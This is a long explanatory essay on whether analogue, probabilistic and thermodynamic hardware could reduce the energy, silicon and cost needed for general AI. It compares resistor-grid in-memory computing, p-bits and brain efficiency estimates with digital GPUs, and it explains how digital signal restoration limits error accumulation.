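# Whether analogue computing could reduce the hardware needed for general AI

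## What analogue, digital and probabilistic computers do

An analogue computer represents numbers as continuous physical quantities, such as voltage, current or the brightness of a beam of light. Engineers design it so that its ordinary physical behaviour carries out the calculation. A digital computer represents every number as a string of 0s and 1s and follows a list of instructions to process those strings. A probabilistic computer contains circuits whose outputs are random by design, with odds that the user can set. These types overlap, since most analogue chips for AI have digital parts and engineers can build a probabilistic computer from analogue or digital circuits.

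Quanta Magazine's *What Is Analog Computing?* traces analogue machines from the Antikythera mechanism, a set of Greek gears that predicted eclipses, through Lord Kelvin's tide-predicting machine to the differential analyser, which Vannevar Bush built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1931 to solve the equations that describe physical change. Operators had to reconfigure Bush's machine by hand for each new equation. Digital computers were easier to program and often more accurate, and they took over almost all computing once transistors became small and cheap.

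Artificial intelligence's heavy use of computing has revived interest in analogue machines. The strongest AI systems of late 2026 are digital. They run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once, and on custom digital chips such as Google's tensor processing units. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, surveyed the alternatives and judged that chips that compute with light, and chips modelled on nerve cells, are not yet ready for production at the scale of the largest models. Digital systems already write software and help with scientific research, so digital machines can do hard thinking. General AI means an AI system able to do most of the mental work that people can do. It is not yet known how much hardware this would take, or whether analogue circuits would reduce the amount.

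*Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues, 2026) reviews mathematical results on what each kind of machine can compute, given enough time and memory. An idealised analogue machine that handled infinitely precise numbers could solve problems that no digital computer can. But if the machine has to tolerate small disturbances, as every real one does, it can solve exactly the same problems as a digital computer. The case for analogue hardware therefore has to rest on solving those problems with fewer resources.

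The present scale of that cost is easiest to see in electricity. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the largest site now operating, Anthropic and Amazon's at New Carlisle in Indiana, at about 1,037 megawatts for the computing equipment alone. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average, and a human brain about 20 watts. (The New Carlisle figure is an estimate; Epoch AI expects such estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about four times in five.)

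### Digital arithmetic and neural networks

A transistor is a switch with no moving parts. The voltage on one terminal controls whether current can flow between the other two. Digital circuits use transistors only fully on or fully off. They treat any voltage near the top of the range as a 1 and any voltage near the bottom as a 0, so the next transistor can restore a slightly disturbed signal to full strength. Dag Spicer of the Computer History Museum remarked in the computing magazine Communications of the ACM that a digital chip is, in this sense, an analogue chip with agreed thresholds.

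In a digital computer, one wire carries one bit, a 0 or a 1. Eight wires together carry one of 256 values, and each additional wire doubles the number of possible values. A signal's precision is the number of distinct values it can reliably carry, stated in bits. Digital designers increase precision by adding wires and transistors.

A digital circuit multiplies much as people do on paper. To multiply 3 (011 in binary) by 5 (101), it produces 011 for the last digit of 101, nothing for the middle digit, and 011 shifted two places left for the first digit. It then adds the rows to get 01111, which is 15. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers takes 64 one-bit products and many additions to combine them, so a digital multiplier needs hundreds of transistors or more.

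AI systems do enormous numbers of these multiplications. A neural network, the kind of program behind nearly all current AI, consists of layers of simple units joined by numbers called weights. Each unit takes the outputs of the layer before, multiplies each one by its own weight, adds up the products, and passes the total through a simple function, for instance one that replaces any negative total with zero. For a unit with two inputs the total is

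*y* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂

where the *x*s are the inputs and the *w*s are the weights. Engineers call one step of this sum, a multiplication followed by an addition to the running total, a multiply-accumulate. Training is the long process that sets the weights. Inference is the use of the finished network, when the weights stay fixed.

Llama 3 70B, a language model that Meta released in 2024, has 70 billion weights, which fill 140 gigabytes at 16 bits each. It generates its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and uses every weight for each token, so each token requires at least 70 billion multiply-accumulates. Some newer models use only a fraction of their weights for each token, but they tend to have more weights.

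### The same sum in a grid of resistors

A resistor's conductance measures how easily current flows through it. By Ohm's law, the current through a resistor equals the voltage across it times its conductance. If the voltage represents an input and the conductance represents a weight, the current represents their product, so no separate multiplier circuit is needed. By Kirchhoff's current law, currents that flow into a shared wire add up, so several resistors connected to one wire produce the sum of these products.

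In practice engineers lay out a grid. Horizontal wires carry the input voltages, vertical wires collect the currents, and a resistor joins the two at every crossing. Here is a grid with two rows and two columns, with conductances in microsiemens (µS) and currents in microamperes (µA):

| | Column A | Column B |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1, at 0.2 volts | 10 µS gives 2 µA | 20 µS gives 4 µA |
| Row 2, at 0.1 volts | 30 µS gives 3 µA | 5 µS gives 0.5 µA |
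| Total current | 5 µA | 4.5 µA |

This can be read as arithmetic if 0.1 volts represents an input of 1 and 10 µS represents a weight of 1, so that 1 µA represents a product of 1. The inputs are 2 and 1. Column A holds the weights 1 and 3, so its total is 2 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 5. Column B holds the weights 2 and 0.5, so its total is 2 × 2 + 1 × 0.5 = 4.5. A digital chip would get the same two answers with four multiply-accumulates. The grid produces both as soon as the currents settle, and a grid of 256 rows by 256 columns would do 65,536 multiply-accumulates in that one step.

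The analogue calculation also uses little energy. The four resistors in the example together give off about 1.6 microwatts of heat. If reading the currents takes ten billionths of a second, each multiply-accumulate uses roughly 0.004 picojoules, a picojoule being a trillionth of a joule. Vartziotis, Kosteli and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Watt-hours*, use a figure of 0.52 picojoules for one operation on the H100, a widely used Nvidia GPU, or about 1 picojoule for a multiplication and an addition. This comparison favours the resistors, because the H100 works to 16 bits and the resistor figure leaves out the converters the grid needs at its edges to turn bits into voltages and currents back into bits. Ulmann and colleagues note that the conversion back into bits can take more energy and area than the analogue calculation itself.

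The grid needs resistors that hold whatever value the user sets. One common choice is resistive memory, whose conductance changes when a voltage pulse is applied and stays at its new value afterwards. Engineers call this approach in-memory computing because the grid both stores the weights and does the arithmetic on them.

A resistor can't have a negative conductance, but about half the weights in a typical network are negative. The usual remedy, described in *Low-Rank-Based Approximate Computation with Memristors* (2025), is to build one grid for the positive weights and another for the negative, then subtract the second current from the first. Attention, the step in which a language model calculates how relevant each earlier word is to the current one, is harder to handle. It multiplies two sets of numbers that both change with the text, so neither can be stored permanently in the grid.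 Rewriting a resistive cell for each new word would take time and energy, and the cells wear out after a limited number of writes. Designers therefore tend to store the fixed weights in the grid and leave attention to digital circuits.

### Why moving the weights costs so much

A conventional digital chip stores its weights separately from its multipliers. In a GPU, most of the weights sit in high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips beside the processor, and the GPU has to fetch them every time it uses them.

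An H100 uses far more energy to fetch a weight from memory than to compute with it. Vartziotis and colleagues put the energy needed to move data from the H100's high-bandwidth memory at 11.68 picojoules per bit, so fetching one 16-bit weight takes about 187 picojoules. The multiply-accumulate that uses the weight takes about 1 picojoule. If Llama 3 70B fetched all its weights to generate one token for a single user, the fetching would take about 13 joules and the arithmetic less than a tenth of a joule.

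Operators reduce the energy used to fetch weights by batching, which means answering many users at once so that one fetch of a weight serves all of them. Vartziotis and colleagues fitted their estimate to reported energy measurements and found that a model with 24 billion weights fetches the equivalent of only a tenth of them per token. Fetching still takes nearly 19 picojoules per weight, against about 3 for the arithmetic, even on their generous count of six operations per weight. Batching also doesn't reduce reads of the key-value cache, the model's running record of each conversation, because the cache differs for each user and the chip reads it again for every token.

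In *Understanding the Power Consumption of Modern High Bandwidth Memory*, Olgun, Galanopoulos and colleagues (2026) measured the power use of three H200s, the H100's successor, while a test program did little except read from memory as fast as possible, about 4.5 terabytes a second. The memory drew 248 watts, about 35% of the chip's 700-watt budget. This is just under 7 picojoules per bit, well below the H100 figure. The H200 has newer memory, and the two figures may not count the same components as memory. On either figure, fetching a weight takes over a hundred times as much energy as using it once. But removing the memory stacks alone would reduce the chip's power use by far less than a factor of a hundred, because the rest of the power budget lies outside them.

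The gap has widened because arithmetic has improved faster than memory. According to *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* (2026), the energy needed for a 32-bit multiplication fell from 3.7 to 1.31 picojoules between 45-nanometre and 7-nanometre chips, while reading 64 bits from ordinary memory stayed at about 1,300 picojoules. High-bandwidth memory reduced that to 250–450 picojoules. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, also report that Nvidia's GPUs became 80 times faster at 64-bit arithmetic between 2012 and 2022, but only 17 times faster at reading memory.

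The resistor grid's strongest attraction is that a 256 by 256 grid takes in 256 numbers and gives out 256, while its 65,536 weights stay in place. Digital designers can also avoid much of this data movement by placing multipliers inside or beside the memory. Cerebras and Groq built digital chips that kept all the weights in fast on-chip memory, but language models soon outgrew the space, and Ma and Patterson note that both companies later had to add external memory. Any analogue chip designed to hold a whole model faces the same space limit. When its makers report a large saving, part of it may come from the analogue arithmetic and part from leaving the weights in place, and digital chips can achieve only the second part.

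### Circuits that are random on purpose

The basic unit of a probabilistic computer is the p-bit, a circuit that flips randomly between 0 and 1 with an adjustable probability. Kaiser and Datta (2021), in *Probabilistic computing with p-bits*, place it between the ordinary bit, which has a definite value, and the qubit of a quantum computer. The chance of a 1 is 1/(1 + e^(−*I*)), where *I* is the p-bit's input, so it is 50% when *I* is 0, about 88% when *I* is 2 and about 12% when *I* is −2. In a network of p-bits, each input is a weighted sum of the other p-bits' outputs, so probabilistic computers also use the multiply-accumulate operation. If the weights are symmetric and the circuit updates connected p-bits in turn, the network visits each pattern of 0s and 1s with a frequency that the weights determine. It therefore draws samples from a probability distribution, which is useful for problems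 that call for many plausible answers rather than one exact answer. Kaiser and Datta estimate that a p-bit built from ordinary digital logic needs about 1,000 transistors. Their proposed alternative ideally needs three transistors and a tiny magnetic device that heat causes to flicker between two states, which supplies the randomness. The largest machines so far are digital. Aadit, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Programmable Probabilistic Computer with 1,000,000 p-bits*, ran a million p-bits on 18 reprogrammable digital chips, with the weights stored beside the circuits that used them.

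### What "less hardware" can mean

People who argue that analogue or probabilistic machines would need less hardware may mean less energy, less silicon or less money, and saving one does not guarantee saving the others.

Energy per operation is the number of joules that one multiply-accumulate takes. A complete figure includes fetching the weight and converting the signals, as well as the arithmetic. Multiplying this figure by the number of operations per second gives the power a data centre needs, before cooling.

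Silicon means the chip area, or the number of chips, that a task requires. The resistor grid starts at a disadvantage because it needs at least one cell for every weight, or two if it uses a pair of grids for positive and negative values. A digital multiplier can process billions of weights one after another, so a digital chip needs far fewer multipliers than the model has weights. With paired grids, Llama 3 70B would need 140 billion cells, which would take up chip area even when idle.

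The total cost of ownership is the cost of the chips, electricity and buildings over the life of the system. Ma and Patterson treat it as a measure of efficiency alongside power, and prices can change independently of physical efficiency. By their figures, a gigabyte of high-bandwidth memory cost 1.35 times as much in 2025 as in 2023, while the price of ordinary memory roughly halved between 2022 and 2025, before shortages raised the price of all memory in 2026. A chip that stored its weights in its own grids could do without much of the high-bandwidth memory, so it might save its owner money even if it saved little energy. A chip that used very little energy could still be a bad purchase if it needed a lot of silicon from a factory that made few of them.

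## The case that analogue and probabilistic hardware would need far less

People who expect large savings from analogue or probabilistic hardware usually start from the human brain. They work in neuroscience, chip design and AI, and they don't all argue the same way, but five premises cover most of what they say:

1. The brain thinks on 12 to 20 watts. "There's nothing magical about being able to think at 20 watts," said Naveen Rao, who heads the chip company Unconventional AI, in Sourcery's *Brain-Inspired AI Chips*.
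2. Thinking is inference under uncertainty, which means working out what is probably true from incomplete evidence, and it tolerates small errors. Eli Sennesh argued this on the discussion forum LessWrong, in the comments on So8res's *MIRI's Approach* (2015). A machine that "expects to get things a little wrong all the time" could still perform well, he wrote, if its task was statistical to begin with.
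3. Digital computers spend energy on exactness that this kind of work then throws away. In Sennesh's words, "what costs all that energy in modern computers is precision, that is, exactitude".
4. Noise, the random jitter that heat causes in every circuit, can supply the randomness that inference needs. Gavin Crooks of the company Normal Computing said in Communications of the ACM's *Thermodynamic Computing Becomes Cool* that thermodynamic computing, his field's name for computing with such noise, "harnesses these inherent fluctuations".
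5. Memory and computing can share one device. The company Extropic wrote in *Thermodynamic Computing From Zero to One* (2025) that its probabilistic chips "store and process information in a completely distributed manner".

Advocates conclude that a machine with these properties could do the same thinking as a digital one using far less energy. All five premises are about energy, not the amount of silicon or money needed.

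The brain's energy advantage looks largest over a lifetime. *Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency of AI* (Toyoizumi, Lau and colleagues, 2026) puts the energy that brains use for learning orders of magnitude below that of AI systems. A brain running at 20 watts for thirty years uses about 5 megawatt-hours. The computing equipment at New Carlisle, the largest AI data centre now operating, uses that much in about 18 seconds.

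The claims about exactness, noise and memory all depend on the voltage and length of a chip's wires. Extropic argues that an ordinary processor uses most of its energy charging wires to move bits around. That energy depends on the wire's capacitance (how much charge it takes to raise its voltage), which grows with length, and on the square of the voltage. A digital chip has to keep its voltage well above the noise, or its circuits will sometimes mistake a 0 for a 1. If a circuit could tolerate such mistakes, its designers could halve the voltage and cut the charging energy to a quarter. Putting the memory beside the arithmetic circuits could save more energy by shortening the wires. Extropic says neither capacitance nor voltage has fallen much in the past decade, and it doesn't expect either to fall much in the next.

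### Precise numbers or random draws

Sennesh was answering Jacob Cannell, another LessWrong user, who had called the brain's efficiency "basically miraculous". By Cannell's count, human intelligence needs 10 watts and about 10¹⁴ switching events a second, while a GPU of the time used more than 10¹⁸. Sennesh found this less surprising. He wrote that a computer that works with probabilities can either store each one as a very precise number or use imprecise parts that are random by nature and represent the probabilities by how often each outcome occurs.

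Suppose a system has to answer "yes" with a probability of 70%. A digital chip stores 0.7 as a string of bits, generates a random number between 0 and 1, and answers "yes" if that number is below 0.7. A p-bit with its input set to about 0.85 gives a 1 on 70% of readings, so one reading is enough. Language models also choose at random at the end of every step. They calculate a probability for each possible next token, usually to 16 bits, and the software picks one according to those probabilities.

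Cannell replied that using a full floating-point operation (one calculation on numbers stored in a form like scientific notation) to do the work of one low-precision synaptic operation wastes "six orders of magnitude or so", a factor of about a million. He thought this strengthened his case, because brain-like AI would have enormous improvements ahead of it even if engineers stopped fitting more transistors on each chip. Sennesh agreed, but only if Cannell could turn "brain-like" into actual principles about what different neural networks calculate.

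The two men disagreed more about how much the brain explains than about hardware, and neither described a circuit. Sennesh's random representation also has a drawback he didn't mention. One reading of the p-bit gives an answer but not the 70% probability behind it. Estimating that probability to within about one percentage point takes some 2,100 readings, and halving the error takes four times as many. Random hardware therefore saves the most when a task needs only one plausible answer, and the least when later steps depend on an accurate intermediate result.

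Cannell didn't derive his factor of a million in the exchange, and it can't be the difference in energy use between brains and current chips. By his figures, a brain uses 10 watts for 10¹⁴ synaptic operations a second, or 0.1 picojoules each. Vartziotis and colleagues give 0.52 picojoules per floating-point operation for an H100, about five times as much. GPUs in 2015 were less efficient than an H100, but by far less than the factor of 200,000 needed to make up the difference.

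His figure makes more sense as a comparison with a physical minimum. In the same thread he estimated that the brain uses perhaps 10⁵ times the minimum energy physically needed for a noisy analogue operation, almost all of it on wiring. An H100 operation would then use about 500,000 times that minimum, or close to six orders of magnitude more. If this is what he meant, the brain shares most of the waste he described.

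### Sarpeshkar's mixture of analogue and digital

The engineering version of the argument is older. Carver Mead, a microelectronics pioneer at Caltech, wrote in 1990 that large analogue systems that adapt to their inputs "use far less power" than conventional ones, according to IEEE Spectrum. Mead's doctoral student Rahul Sarpeshkar tested the idea in *Efficient precise computation with noisy components* (1997) by building an analogue electronic version of the cochlea, the part of the inner ear that separates sound into frequencies. It covered 100 hertz to 10 kilohertz, handled a millionfold range of sound intensity, and used less than half a milliwatt. The human cochlea handles a trillionfold range on an estimated few tens of microwatts, so even a very good analogue chip fell well short of it.

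In *Analog Versus Digital* (1998), Sarpeshkar argued that the most efficient computer mixes analogue and digital computation. A purely analogue circuit puts an entire number on one wire, and keeping that wire quiet enough for the number to be accurate takes a lot of power. A digital circuit avoids this problem but needs many wires and switching events. Based on his calculations of noise and power, Sarpeshkar favoured spreading the information over many wires, each with a moderate signal-to-noise ratio (the strength of the signal relative to the noise).

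Sarpeshkar thought the brain probably uses a hybrid, distributed design, and that this is an underappreciated reason why it needs only 12 watts. Neurons do combine analogue and digital signalling, since each one adds up continuously varying voltages from its inputs and then sends out an all-or-nothing pulse. He later reached a similar view of computing inside living cells. In *Analog synthetic biology*, he found analogue methods much more efficient there than deterministic digital ones, and recommended analogue, probabilistic and hybrid designs.

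A HuffPost column on the 1998 paper gives his estimates that the brain performs 3.6 × 10¹⁵ operations a second and that its advantage over the best digital computers is at least seven orders of magnitude. At 12 watts, the brain would use about 0.003 picojoules per operation. An H100's arithmetic now uses about 160 times as much, excluding the energy to fetch data from memory. The gap has narrowed because digital arithmetic has improved enormously since 1998, while the estimate for the brain is unchanged.

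### Rao and Verdon

The best-funded advocate today is Rao, who founded the AI chip company Nervana and sold it to Intel. SiliconANGLE's *Jeff Bezos backks $475M seed round for chip startup Unconventional AI* (2025) reported that his new company was valued at $4.5 billion at its launch that December, and that Rao had invested $10 million himself. "Natural learning systems never used numerics," he said in The Register's *Unconventional AI scores $475M to tackle AI's energy problem*. He meant that a brain learns through the physics of its own material, without solving equations that describe learning, and he believes silicon can do the same. A digital chip that simulates an oscillating circuit has to calculate the circuit's state again and again in small steps. A real oscillating circuit needs no such calculation, so if a designer can make its motion represent a useful calculation, that calculation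 takes only the energy of the motion. Unconventional AI is working on such oscillators.

a16z, the venture capital firm that co-led the company's funding round, summarised its founding observation as a mismatch: AI models are probabilistic, but the chips that train and run them are not. Sriram Krishnamoorthy of Unconventional AI gave a reason why the mismatch might have lasted. Researchers use matrix multiplication, the grid of multiply-accumulates behind neural networks, because current chips do it well, and chip makers improve it because researchers use it. His slides for *The next substrate for intelligence* set a goal of a thousandfold gain in efficiency within five years. Under a separate heading, "Biology's existence proof", they offer living systems as evidence that computing can run on very little power, with a figure of less than 10 milliwatts.

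Guillaume Verdon, the founder of Extropic, told Communications of the ACM that "AI is naturally amenable to being executed on a stochastic device", meaning one that behaves randomly, because AI is about shaping probability distributions to match data. A GPU multiplies matrices to obtain a list of probabilities and then samples from the list. Extropic wants to skip the multiplication. Its chips are networks of p-bits that draw the samples directly, and each p-bit communicates only with others nearby.

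Verdon estimates gains of about 100 times in niche applications and up to 10,000 times in specific cases. The 10,000 figure comes from simulations of his chips on small benchmarks. Other researchers quoted in the same article were more cautious. David Wolpert, a physicist at the Santa Fe Institute, compared the field's stage to the invention of the transistor and expected it to take decades to reach its full potential. David Atienza of the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne said that scaling the technology up to large language models without losing performance remains a challenge.

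Rao and Verdon both have a commercial interest in the idea they defend, and both use the brain or the statistics of AI to argue that matrix multiplication is a historical accident. Rao wants to replace it with circuits whose physical behaviour carries out a neural network's computation, and he expects digital and analogue computers to coexist. Verdon wants to replace it with circuits that draw samples. He expects the first commercial systems to combine ordinary processors with thermodynamic ones, but thinks the thermodynamic parts will in time take over "significant portions of computational workloads". Both expect some digital chips to remain, so any saving would apply only to the share of the work that moves to the new hardware.

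### How many operations the brain performs

Any claim that the brain is a thousand or a million times more efficient than a chip depends on a count of the brain's operations. The most thorough public attempt at one is Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than thirty experts for the report, which he wrote for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). He estimated how many floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s) would be enough to perform any mental task that a brain can, given the right software, but did not try to find the minimum.

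Carlsmith's preferred method follows the signals between neurons. A neuron sends out brief electrical pulses, called spikes, which reach other neurons through junctions called synapses. Each synapse has a strength, much like a weight in a neural network. The brain has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses, and Carlsmith estimates that the average neuron fires between once a second and once every ten seconds. Many earlier estimates assumed around 100 spikes a second, but the brain doesn't have enough energy for that. He cites a calculation that an average of just 1.8 spikes a second would use more energy than the whole brain consumes.

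Multiplying the number of synapses by neurons' firing rates gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes arriving at synapses every second. In the simplest model, each arrival adds the synapse's strength to the receiving neuron's voltage, which takes one operation. Carlsmith allows up to 100 in case real synapses do something more complicated, which gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Modelling when neurons fire adds a similar amount, from 10¹¹ neurons at between 100 and a million FLOP/s each. He thinks learning probably fits within the same range, and that the brain's other signals, such as slowly spreading chemicals, add little.

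He also considered three other approaches, which he summarised in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020):

| Method | Starting point | Estimate for the whole brain, in FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Signals between neurons | Synapses, firing rates and operations per spike | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| Scaling up from the retina | A simple model of detecting edges and motion | 10¹² to 10¹⁵ |
| Scaling up from the retina | Neural networks that predict the retina's output | 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ |
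| Scaling up from the visual cortex | A neural network that classifies images | 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Physical limit | The least energy needed to erase a bit, on 20 watts | At most about 7 × 10²¹ |
| Communication | Signal traffic in the brain, compared with supercomputers | 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |

The estimate based on the visual cortex shows how much these figures depend on guesswork. An image-classifying network needs about 10⁹ operations per picture, and people recognise about ten pictures a second, so matching that rate would take about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. In the middle case, Carlsmith assumes that human-level recognition would take 100 times as much and that the brain devotes 0.01% to 0.1% of its capacity to the task. That gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for the whole brain, though he calls his inputs "very made-up".

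Under Landauer's principle, erasing one bit must release at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat at room temperature. This physical limit caps how many bits an ideal digital computer could erase per second using as much power as the brain, but it doesn't strictly apply to the brain itself, which may not erase bits the way a chip does.

Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match the human brain, and less than 10% likely that a machine would need more than 10²¹. At the H100's 0.52 picojoules per operation, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s of arithmetic takes about 520 watts, or 26 times the power a brain uses. The low end of his main range, 10¹³ FLOP/s, would take about 5 watts, and the high end, 10¹⁷, about 52 kilowatts. The uncertainty in the brain's operation count alone therefore means that the arithmetic could take less power than a brain or 2,600 times as much.

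Digital hardware can use far more energy fetching data from memory than computing with it. At 10¹⁴ synaptic events a second, the middle of Carlsmith's range, an H100 would need about 52 watts to perform one operation per event. If each event used its own 16-bit weight, fetching the weights from the H100's high-bandwidth memory would take nearly 19 kilowatts. Batching would reduce the power needed for memory a good deal, but it would still be far more than the power needed for the operations. On these numbers, the strongest of the five premises is that memory and computing can share one device, and the claim that exactness wastes most of the energy is much weaker.

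### Whether the brain's efficiency comes from analogue computing

Even a perfect count of synaptic events would not be a count of floating-point operations. In a comment on *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, the LessWrong user Max H called the two quantities "fundamentally incomparable". A chip rated at a million FLOP/s can correctly add or multiply any million pairs of numbers every second. A person might need several minutes to multiply one such pair, which is less than 0.01 FLOP/s. Synaptic events are steps inside one particular system, and the brain can't take an arbitrary list of multiplications and return 10¹⁵ answers. Carlsmith makes the same point with a bridge. If the only bridge in town is made of steel, an engineer can work out how many bricks would be enough to build another, but the question of how many bricks the steel bridge "equals" has no clear answer.

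The choice of what to count can change the result by many orders of magnitude. Chiel, Coggan and colleagues (2026), in *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence*, suspect that the brain's efficiency per operation will stay unknown until somebody defines a biological unit, which they call the BioFlop. They also report an estimate that imitating a human brain in biological detail would take orders of magnitude more energy than the United States produces in a year. Carlsmith's 520 watts is an estimate for matching what the brain can do, while the larger figure is for simulating how the brain does it.

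Comparisons in watts avoid the problem of units but don't account for how much work each system does. The page for Rao and Bornstein's *The 80-Year Bet* (2025) compares the brain's 20 watts with the 4% of US electricity that data centres use, but data centres serve many millions of people at once. Vartziotis and colleagues estimate that a model with 24 billion weights uses about half a joule of chip energy to produce a token. A person who writes 40 words a minute on 20 watts uses 30 joules of brain energy per word. These figures show that the gap between 20 watts and a gigawatt mostly reflects how much work the data centre does. They don't show that digital chips have overtaken the brain, because the model is far less capable than a person and the half joule leaves out cooling and the rest of the computer.

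The brain still shows that general thinking on about 20 watts is physically possible. Cannell argued in a later essay that the brain is already close to the physical limits on energy, speed and memory bandwidth. A contest invited people to find errors in his argument. One entrant worked out that a thick coaxial cable loses about 0.05 femtojoules (a femtojoule is a thousandth of a picojoule) per bit per millimetre, some 200 times less than Cannell's proposed minimum for wires. The organiser, who had once given a talk in support of Cannell's view, ended up "much more skeptical". A cable isn't a wire on a chip, and the example doesn't show how to build a more efficient brain. But if the brain isn't at the limit, a machine that works quite differently might match it.

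The brain's low energy use does not point clearly to analogue circuits either, because the brain differs from a GPU in many other ways. Chiel and colleagues list several. Neurons in the regions used for thought are silent most of the time, which saves energy. Each neuron connects to only a small fraction of the others, and the wiring runs in three dimensions, which keeps connections short. The nervous system also filters out irrelevant signals before they spread. Chiel and colleagues cite an estimate that energy use grows in proportion to the number of neurons in the brain, but in proportion to the square of that number in a flat chip that multiplies every input by every weight. Digital designers can copy much of this. For example, Intel's Loihi 2 is a digital chip whose artificial neurons communicate only when they spike.

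Carlsmith cites estimates that a synapse stores between a fraction of a bit and about five bits of information, and he guesses that 8-bit arithmetic would be enough to model one. This supports the view that thinking tolerates imprecise numbers, but a digital chip can also work with imprecise numbers by using fewer bits.

Randomness is the brain's closest similarity to the hardware Verdon wants to build. When a spike reaches a synapse, the synapse releases its chemical signal only some of the time, with a probability that ranges from below 10% to above 90% across synapses. If the brain uses this randomness to represent uncertainty, as Sennesh's argument suggests, probabilistic chips would copy something important. Carlsmith suspects that the randomness has more to do with saving resources, because a more reliable synapse needs more release sites, and he notes that many models of neural networks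 leave it out. Erik De Schutter, a neuroscientist he interviewed, considered it an open question whether the brain uses the randomness in more complicated ways.

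## The case for continuing with digital chips

Digital scaling means getting more computing from smaller transistors, better chips and larger data centres while keeping numbers as exact bits. The strong claim is that this is the only route to general AI, and the weaker claim is that it is the best route for now.

The brain is evidence against the strong claim that general intelligence requires digital chips, because it thinks without being one. Digital hardware could still be the only kind people will manage to build at the necessary scale, but Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks and the best-known advocate on the digital side, doesn't go that far. In the lecture abstract *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (2023), he wrote that large digital systems are "probably far better at acquiring knowledge" than brains, but accepted that analogue machines could run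 on very little power. Other researchers make a weaker, practical case for digital chips. Shaolei Ren of the University of California, Riverside, told Communications of the ACM that current approaches can become more efficient while the new ones develop, and Patel and Singh objected that light-based and brain-like chips are not ready yet.

Supporters of digital chips mainly argue that digital circuits remove noise from their own signals, that one digital multiplier can run any model, and that engineers can copy digital weights exactly.

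### How digital circuits stop errors from building up

An inverter, the simplest digital gate, turns a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1. Suppose a chip uses 0 volts for a 0 and 0.8 volts for a 1. The inverter's output hardly changes while its input is near either end of that range, and changes quickly as the input passes the middle, at about 0.4 volts. If interference pushes a 0 up to 0.1 volts, the inverter might put out 0.79 volts instead of 0.8. The next inverter then receives an input only 0.01 volts off, and its output might be off by 0.001. Each gate draws a fresh signal from the power supply and passes on only a small fraction of the error it received, so a signal can go through millions of gates and arrive intact.

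An error survives only if a single disturbance pushes the signal past the midpoint, and the chance of that falls extremely fast as the voltage rises. The table assumes that disturbances follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 millivolts and that the chip has 10¹⁸ switching events a second, Cannell's 2015 figure for a GPU.

| Supply voltage | Distance to the midpoint | Chance of a mistake per event | Mistakes on the whole chip |
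|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 volts | 0.4 volts | 3 × 10⁻⁸⁹ | Effectively none |
| 0.4 volts | 0.2 volts | 8 × 10⁻²⁴ | One every day and a half |
| 0.2 volts | 0.1 volts | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | About 300 billion a second |

Advocates of analogue and probabilistic chips are right that this reliability costs energy, but the extra energy buys an enormous reduction in mistakes. (Real chips also keep their voltage up because transistors differ from one another and slow down at low voltages.)

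An analogue circuit can't clean up its signal like this. The inverter works because only two voltages are valid, so anything in between must be a disturbed version of one of them. In a resistor grid, any current in the range is valid. If a column should produce 5 microamperes and produces 5.05, the circuit can't separate the extra 0.05 from the signal, and an amplifier would enlarge both.

Small errors add up as the signal passes through the network. Llama 3 70B sends each token through 80 layers, one after another. Suppose each layer ran on analogue hardware and introduced an error of 1%. If the errors are random, they partly cancel, and the typical total grows with the square root of the number of layers. If every layer errs in the same direction, the errors compound.

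| Analogue layers in a row | Typical error if each is randomly 1% off | Error if each is 1% too high |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 3% | 10% |
| 80 | 9% | 122% |
| 1,000 | 32% | Result about 21,000 times too large |

Language models rescale their numbers in every layer. This would remove an excess that all the numbers shared equally, but not errors that vary from one resistor to the next, as most manufacturing flaws do.

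Converting analogue values back to bits between layers doesn't remove the errors already in them. An 8-bit converter divides its range into 256 steps of about 0.4% each. If the analogue value is off by 1% of the range, the converter outputs a number two or three steps away from the right one, and the digital circuits pass that number on without correcting it.

Language models do have one natural point of restoration, the choice of a token. The list of possible tokens is fixed, so a small error in the calculated probabilities usually leaves the choice unchanged. An answer of 1,000 tokens involves 80,000 layers of calculation, but errors mostly build up over only 80 layers at a time. Some carry over from one token to the next in the key-value cache.

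Digital AI isn't exact either. One common 16-bit format rounds each number by up to about 0.4%, and those rounding errors also accumulate through the layers. With digital chips, though, designers choose where the rounding happens and can shrink it by adding bits. Signal restoration keeps a stored number the same however often the chip reads it, but doesn't correct errors the number already had when it was stored.

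Errors caused by analogue noise matter more for general AI, which has to carry out long tasks, than for a classifier that makes one decision per picture. Menachem Stern, a physicist at the AMOLF institute in the Netherlands who builds analogue learning circuits, doesn't think noise matters much for machine learning. He told Communications of the ACM that tasks such as image recognition have an accepted level of accuracy, often between 70% and 90%. That is a reasonable argument for image recognition, but a system that gets each step of a long task right 90% of the time, and can't notice its mistakes, has about a 0.003% chance of completing 100 steps without one. At 99.9% per step, the chance is about 90%.

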